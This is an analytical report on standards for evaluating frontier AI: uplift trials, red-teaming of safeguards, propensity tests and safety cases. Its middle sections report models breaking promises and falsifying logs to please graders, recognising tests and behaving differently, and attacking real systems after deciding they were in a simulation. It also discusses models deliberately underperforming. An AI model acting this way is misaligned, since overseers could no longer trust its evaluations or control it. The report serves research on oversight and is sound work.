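| Participants know they have AI | Expectations may affect how they work | Hide the groups from graders and analysts |
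| Developers withhold details | Readers can't tell what the study did | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for selected readers |
| People apply the result to other models or later years | Decisions rest on outdated evidence | Several studies with different designs, and clear limits on each |

The researchers interviewed a third of the 53 experts they contacted, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the table is better as a checklist than as a guide to how often each problem occurs. Paskov and colleagues judged that only the fifth problem, a model that changes during the study, has little or no precedent in other fields. This problem affected the laboratory trial, whose participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last weeks.

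Small samples are common too. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups, a trial has 80% power to detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to about 44%.

The choice of comparison may have the greatest effect on a release decision. In an invented example, 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 25% with last year's model and 28% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over the internet alone but three over last year's model. The second figure is useful for deciding whether to release the new model, since the old one is already available. But if every developer compares only with the previous release, five successive rises of three points, each of which looks harmless, add up to 15. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A standard should call for both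 comparisons, which requires a third group of participants.

Paying a bonus for success encourages participants to try as hard as a determined attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus, so they had little to gain by cheating but also less reason to work as hard as someone with a real goal.

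### Safe stand-ins, ethics and cost

Researchers can't ask beginners to make a dangerous virus or attack a real company, so misuse trials rely on safer substitutes. The laboratory trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, so the trial's success rates overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. But a model might also help with these steps, so the trial could miss some of the uplift.

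Even a safe task teaches people skills that they could misuse, and a detailed report could teach those skills to others. An independent ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing it. The advisory board also included a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers that helped pay for the study. The funders had no authority over the design, but the advisory board authorised publication, so a standard should keep that decision away from companies with an interest in the result.

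The consent procedure can affect a trial's results as well as the participants' rights. J-PAL's *Define intake and consent process* warns that it influences who joins and who leaves a study, and therefore the study's statistical power and bias. Some people will decline a trial once they learn that it concerns weapons or crime, and they may differ from those who take part.

Secrecy could also bias the public evidence. For commercial or security reasons, practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. If researchers are more likely to withhold a study that finds a dangerous increase, the published ones will make models look safer than they are. Registering every trial confidentially with a regulator would at least let the regulator see how many go unpublished.

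Trials with human participants also take a lot of time and money. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. A trial of the same length with 290 people per group would take around 86,000 participant hours, and staff and equipment would add to the cost. A developer can't repeat that for every release. Developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and no one can rerun a trial with novices the way they rerun a benchmark.

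A finding of no uplift goes out of date sooner than a finding of uplift, because the next model might help novices even if the older one didn't. If an older model clearly helped novices, a more capable one with similar safeguards probably will too.

### When to require a trial

A standard should require a trial only when a claim depends on what people achieve with the model and cheaper tests leave real doubt about it. As in the cyberattack example, a misuse trial is unnecessary if the model fails even basic tasks after serious elicitation, or completes the whole task from a beginner's vague request. The developer can also avoid a trial by accepting that the model gives dangerous help and adding appropriate safeguards. It must then prove that the safeguards work, which is usually cheaper than proving that nobody would benefit from the model without them.

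A trial is worth the expense when a developer wants to release a highly capable model with weaker safeguards, claiming that novices can't make use of it. Neither a benchmark nor a small trial that finds no uplift can support that claim, though a small trial with an alarming result can still justify caution. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

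The evidence required for a claim of benefit should depend on the stakes. A company selling a writing assistant can compare customers who get a new feature early with those who get it later, as one interviewee suggested. The comparison works best if the company picks the early group at random. An AI product that changes how doctors detect cancer needs a trial before hospitals rely on it, preferably one that follows patients long enough to see whether their health improves.

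NIST's guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, is still a draft. A regulator that adopts the final version could also require the developer to first run a pilot large enough to estimate how many people succeed without the model. If almost nobody does, the developer can lengthen the main trial, choose an easier task or measure progress through intermediate steps, and register that choice before the main trial begins.

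## Testing safeguards and behavioural tendencies

A developer that skips the uplift trial and assumes its model gives dangerous help has to prove that its safeguards keep people from getting that help. The usual method is red teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says red teaming differs from a benchmark because the setting is adversarial and human experts adapt to the model's responses. If the experts get through, the developer knows that the safeguards can fail, but failing to get through doesn't prove the safeguards are strong, because the experts may have run out of time.

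Propensity tests, which give a model the chance to misbehave, have a similar weakness. A model that behaves well throughout may be trustworthy, or it may be behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

### Setting the terms of a safeguard test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
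2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, and have third parties either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

In the first step, a developer might turn its rule against cyberattacks by users into a requirement that its safeguards prevent them. Nobody could prove that requirement as worded, because it covers every possible attacker, so the developer has to specify how much skill, time and money the attacker has. A standard could require the developer to settle this and the other points below before the test. The examples are invented.

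| What to fix or report | Example | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Working help with breaking into a company's network | Testers count rude answers as breaks, or ignore partial help |
| Attacker | No security training, 40 hours, $1,000, access to published jailbreaks | The developer picks a weak attacker after seeing the results |
| Product | The free chatbot with an ordinary account | The result comes from a version with stronger safeguards |
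| Testers | Ten outside specialists, paid the same whatever they find | Staff stop looking when a release date is near |
| Stopping rule | All 400 hours, even after a break | The developer ends the test at a convenient moment |
| Effort | Hours, attempts and spending for each tester | Two days' work looks the same as two months' |
| Outcome | Every break, how long it took, and how useful the answers were | Readers see only "passed" |

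GovAI, a research organisation, found that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, since an attacker gains little if the model then gives poor answers. GovAI also wants separate results for each major version of the product, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It recommends reporting the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block as well, because a chatbot that refused every question about biology would otherwise pass easily.

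The stopping rule needs particular care because developers repair faults as testers find them. Suppose testers break the safeguards after 20 hours, again after another 35, and again after another 10, and developers repair the fault each time. The testers then find nothing for 100 hours. Reporting "no break found in 100 hours" would be true, but it would omit the three new breaks found in the first 65 hours, an average of one every 22 hours. A reader who knew about them would expect more faults to remain.

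Developers have published some of this evidence. In its critical commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards against biological misuse were fairly robust. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to build such evidence into a safety case.

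### What 100 hours without a break can show

Suppose that experts find breaks at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is:

e^(−rT)

If experts break a safeguard at an average rate of 0.03 times per hour, they have a 5% chance of finding no break in 100 hours. At 95% confidence, 100 hours without a break therefore rule out only rates above 0.03 per hour, or about one break every 33 hours. If experts cost $200 an hour, the developer can claim that an equally skilled attacker should expect to spend at least about $6,700 to break the safeguard. That may deter a casual attacker, but it won't deter a criminal gang.

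The safeguards could be much better than this lower limit and still fail soon after release. If experts need 1,000 hours on average to find a way past them, a 100-hour test will find nothing about 90% of the time. But if 1,000 equally skilled people each try for ten hours after the release, they should find about ten ways past the safeguards. To show that experts need at least 1,000 hours on average, the developer would need about 3,000 hours of expert testing in which nobody succeeds.

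The formula counts all hours equally, which favours the developer. If ten people work ten hours each, they may spend most of that time learning how the product behaves, and one person working 100 hours may keep pursuing the same bad idea. A standard should therefore require developers to report the hours per tester as well as the total.

The calculation also covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one that works, others can copy it with almost no effort. A red-team result is therefore better evidence about a lone attacker than about the public. To support a claim about the public, the developer must also show how quickly it detects and fixes published jailbreaks. GovAI found that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model and omit parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

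### The unfinished ISO/IEC standard

There is no international standard for AI red teaming yet. ISO/IEC registered a project to develop one, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025. The project is listed at stage 20.00, which means a committee has added it to its work programme. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as an approved work item (AWI), under the entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. If the project takes the usual three years, the standard will be published in 2028.

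The planned document will cover all types of AI system and explain how to identify risks, plan and run an assessment, and report the findings. The scope describes this as guidance, so much of it may be written as recommendations ("should") instead of requirements ("shall"). The scope doesn't mention the attacker's budget or a stopping rule, although both would fit under planning and reporting.

A companion part, TS 42119-8, will cover systems that take in and produce text. It will include requirements and guidance, use red teaming as one of its methods and build on part 7. ISO lists it as an approved work item too, with a draft from the working group. Until these parts are published, a buyer who wants a red-team test of a certain quality has to write the terms into the contract.

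### Building and scoring a propensity test

To test a propensity, the tester creates a situation in which the model can reach its goal by doing something wrong, then records what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called Broken Promises Coding. An agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and using the tool to complete its coding task. The score is the share of runs in which it breaks the promise. In another test, Log Falsification, the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

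Actions like these are easy to score, but the reasons behind them are harder to establish. An agent might break its promise because it is willing to deceive, because it has lost track of the promise, or because it thinks the supervisor is fictional. The model's written reasoning can help, but Højmark and colleagues found that this reasoning often doesn't match the final action closely enough to explain it.

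Small differences in a model's training text can also change the result. The researchers gave an early training version of OpenAI's o3 extra training on documents about honesty and task completion. It then broke its promise much less often, even when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means. They suspect that so much text about honesty simply drew the model's attention to promises. A scenario full of warnings about lying could have the same effect and make a model look more honest than it is in ordinary work.

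A model's behaviour also depends on the setting. It may try to please the user in a chat, but in a coding task that resembles its training, it may reason about how a grader will score it. Højmark and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a standard should require developers to do the same. Developers should also have to test several versions of each scenario, with different wording and settings, and report the worst result alongside the average.

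### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens external validity because real use lacks the clues that reveal a test. It can distort results in either direction. A model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake, as in the July incidents, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A model may also behave better because it expects to be graded. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a model decided to follow the users' wishes over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice.

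Most of the available figures concern a related tendency, reasoning about the grader. In tests designed to bring this out, two training versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader.

Developers have also looked for awareness in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its published report on the model's testing, describes a monitor that reads this activity. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In June, Anthropic found that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during Claude Fable 5's training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal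 representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

These numbers show that a tester can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. None of them measures the share of safety tests that a model recognises. The o3 figures come from tests full of clues about grading, which pushes them up, and the 5% comes from training and leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

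The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report evaluation awareness whenever it is explicit in a model's output, and to discuss how it might affect the validity of the results. It warns that awareness can't be ruled out when the output doesn't mention it, and calls measuring unstated awareness an open line of research. Its document doesn't cover propensity tests, where the problem is probably worst, but the advice would work there as well.

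A standard could also call for separate results for runs in which the model mentions being tested and runs in which it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the 300 runs in which it mentions being tested and in 5% of the other 700. The overall rate is 3.8%, but 5% is a better guide to real use. Even 5% could be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 700 tests without saying so.

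Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but this sometimes conflicts with safety. Anthropic's rules for cyber tests require prompts to list permitted targets and network boundaries. Few real users include these details, so the model may infer from them that it is in a test.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work mainly at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models do what their developers intend or what they think their grader will reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader automatically scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues high scores behaves identically to one that follows its developer's intentions, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

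They did this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader wanted one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI model behaved, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

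The test had to contrast the two parties' preferences because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models guessed that the others wanted the same thing. A model that learned the grader liked a certain coding style might then have adopted it to please users rather than the grader.

The team tested four versions of o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. For most of the work, they used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against every other party. Little changed in the pairs without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the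 other two.

The researchers then made the choice one between honesty and finishing the task, and ran Broken Promises Coding about 300 times in each condition.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

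The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. A tester who saw only the 9% figure would have called it fairly honest. The pattern was similar on Log Falsification.

To check the method, the team applied it to models that researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party but did poorly on a model trained to please users. It also gave much higher readings for a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat. On one style choice, that model's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model trained the same way, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

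The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It is weaker evidence about released models, because it covers a single training run of an older model, leaves out the safety training they get, and uses mostly short programming tasks. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked, so if it found nothing in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was sound or the method had failed.

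### How much a clean result can prove

Some researchers would accept propensity tests as serious evidence if the scenarios were realistic and interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, supported the results. The work on Claude Fable 5 suggests that testers could get this support by suppressing a model's internal signs of being watched. If the model still behaved well, its good behaviour would be harder to dismiss as an act.

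Sceptics reply that no behavioural test can settle the question for a model capable enough to recognise tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, makes a milder version of this argument about capabilities. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so developers know that their protections must cover more than the tests found, but not how much more. With propensities, the model may widen the gap between test results and behaviour in use. Højmark and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that behaves perfectly whenever it thinks someone is evaluating it and very differently once in use.

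Passing a behavioural test can be weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises the test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and doesn't misbehave in 100 independent runs. If it recognised none of them, the result rules out rates of misbehaviour above about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it recognised 90, only the other ten runs count, and the result rules out only rates above about 26%. If it recognised all 100, the result rules out nothing, and running more tests that it recognises wouldn't help.

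So the dispute is largely about whether anyone can estimate the share of tests that a model fails to recognise. Interpretability could in principle supply that estimate, but if a monitor detects awareness of being tested in 5% of episodes, we still don't know how many other aware episodes it missed. Suppressing a model's awareness might also change other things about it, a concern Højmark and colleagues raise about their own method.

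For now, the sceptics have the better case on the most capable models. A standard should let a developer report that its model behaved well in certain scenarios, but not conclude from this alone that the model won't deceive people in use. Bad results deserve more weight. If a model breaks its promise in 87% of runs, the developer should have to explain why, even if the model identified the runs as a possible test.

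A developer that wants to rely on an awareness monitor should first test it on models trained to hide a known tendency, and report how often it fails. But Højmark and colleagues caution that a little extra training probably gives a model only a superficial habit, which may be easier to detect than one that develops over a full training run.

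## The evidence a developer must supply

By this stage a developer may have benchmark scores, agent logs, a trial with people and a red-team report. Outsiders can't judge a model from these results alone, so the developer has to organize them into an evidence file with two layers, a record and an argument. The record describes what the testers did and found, in enough detail for a reader to spot mistakes. The argument explains why those findings support the developer's claim. Without both, readers have to guess what the scores are supposed to prove or take the developer's word for them.

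### The record

A reader can learn very little from the statement "Our model solved 12% of the hacking tasks." The tasks may have been unusually hard, the testers may have stopped the agent after ten minutes, or last year's model may have solved 3%. To judge the result, a reader needs the ten items in the left column of the table below. "Deviations" are departures from the test plan or from a benchmark's usual method.

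Three documents cover much of this evidence. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains NIST's draft templates for what developers tell the public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The NIST column gives the draft's "default profile", which is more demanding than its base template.

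| Field | EU Model Report | NIST default profile | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | All versions on the market and how they differ | Enough to identify the model (required) | Exact version tested |
| Claim | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would undermine that | The use tested, if there are several | The threat, and results that would rule it in or out |
| Items | At least five random inputs and outputs per evaluation | Description of the dataset (recommended) | Number, type and one example |
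| Elicitation | How testers elicited the model | No separate field | Techniques in detail, and which safeguards were on |
| Settings | How testers ran the evaluation | Evaluation methods (recommended) | Number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Graders | How testers scored the answers | Whether people, software or both did the evaluation | Who or what graded, and checks on their agreement |
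| Uncertainty | No margin of error on the list | Optional | Margin of error |
| Baselines | Human scores where applicable, and other model versions | No separate field | Human scores, or another comparison with reasons |
| Deviations | Not on the list | No separate field | Changes to the benchmark's usual method |
| Limits | Limits of the safeguards | Weaknesses that users might miss (recommended) | Disagreements about what the results mean |

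STREAM is the most complete of the three, but it is voluntary and covers one kind of test in one field. Most of its questions would apply equally well to a hacking benchmark, and STREAM says it should be fairly simple to extend. It grades only how a test is reported, not how good the test is.

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer first sends its reasons for going ahead. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and compare the model's risk with safeguards to its risk when fully elicited. The developer must also attach any available reports from outside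 evaluators or justify not using one, and keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years.

The random samples are a good idea, because a developer can't pick its most flattering transcripts. But five are too few to reveal most faults. NIST's testing centre, for example, found cheating in 4.8% of logs on its version of CVE-Bench. The chance that five random logs include at least one such case is:

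1 − (1 − 0.048)^5 ≈ 0.22

The AI Office would need 47 logs for a 90% chance. The Code lets it ask for more samples, and it should for any result used to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Signatories give the public only a summary of the report, without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office has apparently begun to ask for more than the standard file. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 the office sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on their internal security practices, including how they test models for cybersecurity risks.

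### NIST's optional fields

NIST's base template for models requires only the field that identifies the model, so a developer could comply fully without reporting a single test. The default profile recommends evaluation, which the base template makes optional, but leaves margins of error and third-party evaluation optional.

Amironesei and Dunietz wanted templates that would fit any organisation and any kind of model. They let anyone tighten the templates for a particular use by writing a profile that makes optional fields compulsory. A regulator or a group of hospitals could write a profile that requires safety test results, and a developer that claimed to conform to it would have to supply them. Without such a profile, the templates will mainly make documentation easier to find and compare.

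They also leave out AI systems. NIST defines a "model" as the architecture and the trained parameters, so a filter that blocks dangerous answers falls outside it. A developer whose safety claim depends on that filter would have to document it elsewhere. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected to this gap before the July draft appeared, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature and has left them for later. It took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026.

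### Three model reports against the checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled any disagreements. They then gave each company's safety team a chance to object.

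STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives such as human and automatic grading count as one. Of the 23, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met only 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another's reporting practices. But no report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

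Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. When the test's creator, SecureBio, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the gain.

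Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher on three of the six tests and plausibly matched the experts on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published none of them. One example, with the dangerous part removed, would have shown readers whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

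All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, so they are poor evidence of what developers do now. They were also among the most detailed of their time, and some companies published too little about these tests for Reed and colleagues to score.

### What 100,000 published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines public reporting on a much larger scale. It presents a system that combines benchmark descriptions, test-run records and model information, and shows readers what is missing. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on MATH-500, a version of the test that Artificial Analysis ran.

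The researchers checked whether each result came with a few basic settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. For agent tests, the system found no record of the evaluation plan or of the limits on the agent. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none.

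The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with a median of three of the 28 fields (10.7%) complete. None had a link to a preregistered plan. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could compare it with another. Different organisations had measured the same thing in 181 cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

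These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The system takes its data from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so it may miss a setting that a developer gave in a long report. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies many of the 28 fields, which would lower the median regardless of what the benchmarks' creators had written. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, and two careful testers can differ by that much on a small benchmark. Still, a regulator who has to search a 200-page document for a temperature setting isn't much better off than one who doesn't have it. The NIST draft recommends publishing a machine-readable version alongside the ordinary report, and a standard could require this for the basic fields with little extra work.

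Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks. That suits a public database, which would lose contributors if incomplete entries were penalized. But a regulator deciding whether to accept a safety claim needs a list of required fields.

### What state laws make public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially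 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers give some information only to the state. They report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of how they assess risks from models they use internally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to the California law. The New York law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

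So Californians are entitled to a summary of the evidence, while the EU's AI Office is entitled to most of the evidence itself. SB 53 has no list of fields like STREAM's, so a developer could summarise a hacking test without giving the number of tasks or the agent's budget. But any competitor, journalist or former employee who reads a false public summary can challenge it, while checking a confidential file depends on the few officials who have time to study it. The two approaches work better together, and a developer can prepare for both at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for instance, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

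### Safety cases

The argument in an evidence file is usually a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. The developer then supports the smallest claims with evidence and explains how each set of smaller claims supports the claim above it.

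Suppose a developer claims that an agent can't break into office networks and supplies a log of failed attempts as evidence. The developer must also explain why failure on these test networks, with these tools and this budget, means the agent would fail on others. The argument can fail at that step even if every number in the log is right.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a "Validity Case", a relative of the safety case meant for AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools. In their example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts which employees will leave within a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The model's accuracy supports only the forecast, and only for people like those the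 employer hired before. It is not evidence that low-scoring applicants are lazy or that rejecting them would improve recruitment.

In a Validity Case, the institution states the exact claim behind a decision and shows that its data measure what it says they measure. It considers rival explanations, explains why the evidence applies to the people and setting involved, and says how far anyone may rely on the result. It also states who will respond to challenges and what would require a new assessment. An assessor then decides what happens next. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must rewrite or withdraw it. If the evidence is too weak, the institution can collect more or narrow the use. If new evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on the system and reconsider past decisions.

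Dangerous-capability tests need different evidence, but the rule against combining everything into a single risk score also applies to them. Mukundan and colleagues reject such a score because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another. They cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote more concise and coherent hospital summaries than doctors, but left out more and made more errors. An average quality score could hide the omissions, which may be what harms a patient.

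The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a safety claim depends on four premises, and a reviewer is 99%, 99%, 95% and 60% confident in them. The average is 88%. But the claim needs all four to be true, so the reviewer can't be more than 60% confident in it. Adding up the doubts gives the lowest figure consistent with those numbers:

1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.40) = 0.53

The reviewer's confidence should therefore be between 53% and 60%. This range applies only when the claim needs every premise. If a developer argues that novices get no dangerous help because the model lacks the ability, and also that the safeguards would block it anyway, either argument could be enough. The developer has to show in the safety case whether the claim needs all of its premises or whether separate arguments could each support it.

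### A small safety case and its weak points

Suppose a developer claims this about a fairly small model: "Version 3, running as an agent with standard hacking tools and $500 of computing per attempt, can take control of fewer than 1% of fully updated office networks with 20 computers." The numbers are illustrative. The developer's case for this claim has five premises, all of which must be true.

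| Premise | Evidence in the file | A reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The test networks are like those in the claim | 30 networks built to a written specification, all of which human experts could break into | One contractor built all 30 and may have repeated its habits |
| Testers brought out the model's full ability | Log of two weeks' elicitation on separate practice networks | The agent was still improving when it reached the budget |
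| The agent can break into fewer than 1% of such networks | No success in ten attempts at each network | These are not 300 independent tests |
| The model was trying | No sign in its written reasoning that it held back | It could hold back without writing about it |
| Customers get the model that the developer tested | Matching version numbers | The developer added training after the test without changing the number |

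The objection to the third premise does the most damage. Ruling out a 1% share takes 299 independent failures, so 300 look sufficient. But repeated attempts at one network are no more independent than repeated runs of one prompt. In the worst case, the developer has only 30 independent tests, which at 95% confidence rule out only shares above:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The developer can weaken the claim to 10% or test the agent on 299 different networks. A reviewer should not accept the excellent elicitation log as a substitute for either.

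The budget is harder to fix. Suppose a break-in has six stages, and the agent completes two on average with $50 of computing and four with $500. It never finishes, so a file that reported only successes would show zero in both cases and conceal the trend, which suggests that $5,000 might be enough. A criminal who expects a large ransom would spend that. The claim may still be true as worded, since it includes the $500 limit, but the reviewer would object that it doesn't support the developer's decision to release the model. The obvious remedy is to run some attempts with the larger budget.

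To check whether the model was trying, the reviewer could ask the developer to briefly train a copy further on other hacking exercises. If the copy then did far better than so little training could explain, the original was probably holding back. If it didn't, holding back would be less likely but still possible. The reviewer would also ask for the date of the last training run, which takes one line in the record and would have revealed the mismatch in the fifth premise.

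### Selective evidence and paperwork

The developer writes the case, so it can leave things out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives examples from other industries, such as the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In a milder version, an AI developer could report only tests of the model with its safeguards on, which would show little about how the model behaves once someone bypasses them.

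Developers could be required to report contrary results. The Code has a version of this rule, since it demands all relevant results, but the developer decides what is relevant. A stricter rule would require a list of every evaluation the developer started on the model, with a reason for each one missing from the file. An auditor could check the list against the computing logs. It would also help if the developer stated the claim and the pass mark before testing.

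A complete and honest file can still be useless if nobody thinks hard about it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm that. AI developers face the same temptation when they write a safety case for a model that already has a launch date.

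Mukundan and colleagues accept that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and say somebody still has to test whether the Validity Case improves decisions. Adding more fields to the template won't solve this. A short case with five premises and the strongest known objection to each would be more useful than a long one without objections. STREAM moves in this direction by requiring developers to report notable disagreements over the results and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Someone independent enough to reject the file also has to read it.

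### Trade secrets and hazardous detail

Developers can fairly keep some things private, such as a model's architecture or an elicitation technique that took months to develop. But most of the record, such as the number of test items, the margin of error and the grader's agreement with human experts, gives competitors little of commercial value. Developers can give the sensitive parts to a regulator that must keep them confidential, as the Code provides.

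Detailed results can also help attackers, for example by revealing which steps of making a weapon the model explains well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The public would see the main findings, the results of public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Trusted organisations would also see the full threat models and methods. Specific weaknesses and private datasets would stay private. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out a hazardous detail can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

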